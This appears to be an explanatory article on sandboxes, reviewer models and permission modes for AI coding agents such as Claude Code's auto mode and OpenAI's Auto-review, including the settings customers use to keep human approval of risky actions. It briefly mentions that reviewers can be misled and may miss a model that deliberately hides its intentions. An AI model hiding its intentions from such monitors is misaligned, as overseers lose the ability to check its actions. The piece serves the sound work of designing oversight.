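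Agents need some dangerous access to be useful. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network weakens the isolation. Trębacz and colleagues report that users frustrated by tight limits switched Codex to full access, which turns the sandbox off.

The refund shop can't take away its agent's ability to pay, but it can limit that ability. The agent could use a payment service that sends money only to the card the customer paid with, and never more than she paid. No model would need to check for payments to strangers or refunds of ten times the price, because the service would block them. A reviewer model or a person would still need to catch other mistakes, such as refunding a customer who kept the coffee machine.

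OpenAI similarly recommends that if the reviewer gets too many routine requests, the developer first adjust the sandbox to allow them. It advises narrow changes, such as access to one extra folder or permission for one exact test command.

### What people still approve themselves

Both companies warn against relying completely on their reviewers. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and calls auto mode a step backwards for anyone who already reads every prompt carefully. OpenAI says that Auto-review does not guarantee security and that its testers found cases where it could be misled. OpenAI also warns that the reviewer is not designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which is one reason to monitor whole runs as well.

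Some of Anthropic's customers set similar limits on what agents do without a person's review. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts on the Claude website, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed changes for him to review. His team gives these overnight agents tasks with a measurable result, so the agents can measure their progress. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he checks each review before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, approves each action himself when he works on live infrastructure.

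The company that sells the product chose these customers, so they don't show how typical users behave. Their exceptions are still sensible, because a message can't be unsent and a mistake on a live system immediately affects the people who use it. Claude Code users can keep such exceptions in auto mode by adding a rule that requires their approval before a particular command runs. The reviewer can't override that rule.

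More people will now depend on these settings. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The December version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* confirms this for sessions in a terminal or VS Code, if the user has a recent enough version. Non-interactive runs still start in manual mode, according to the handbook, so a developer who wants the reviewer to approve actions overnight has to turn on auto mode.
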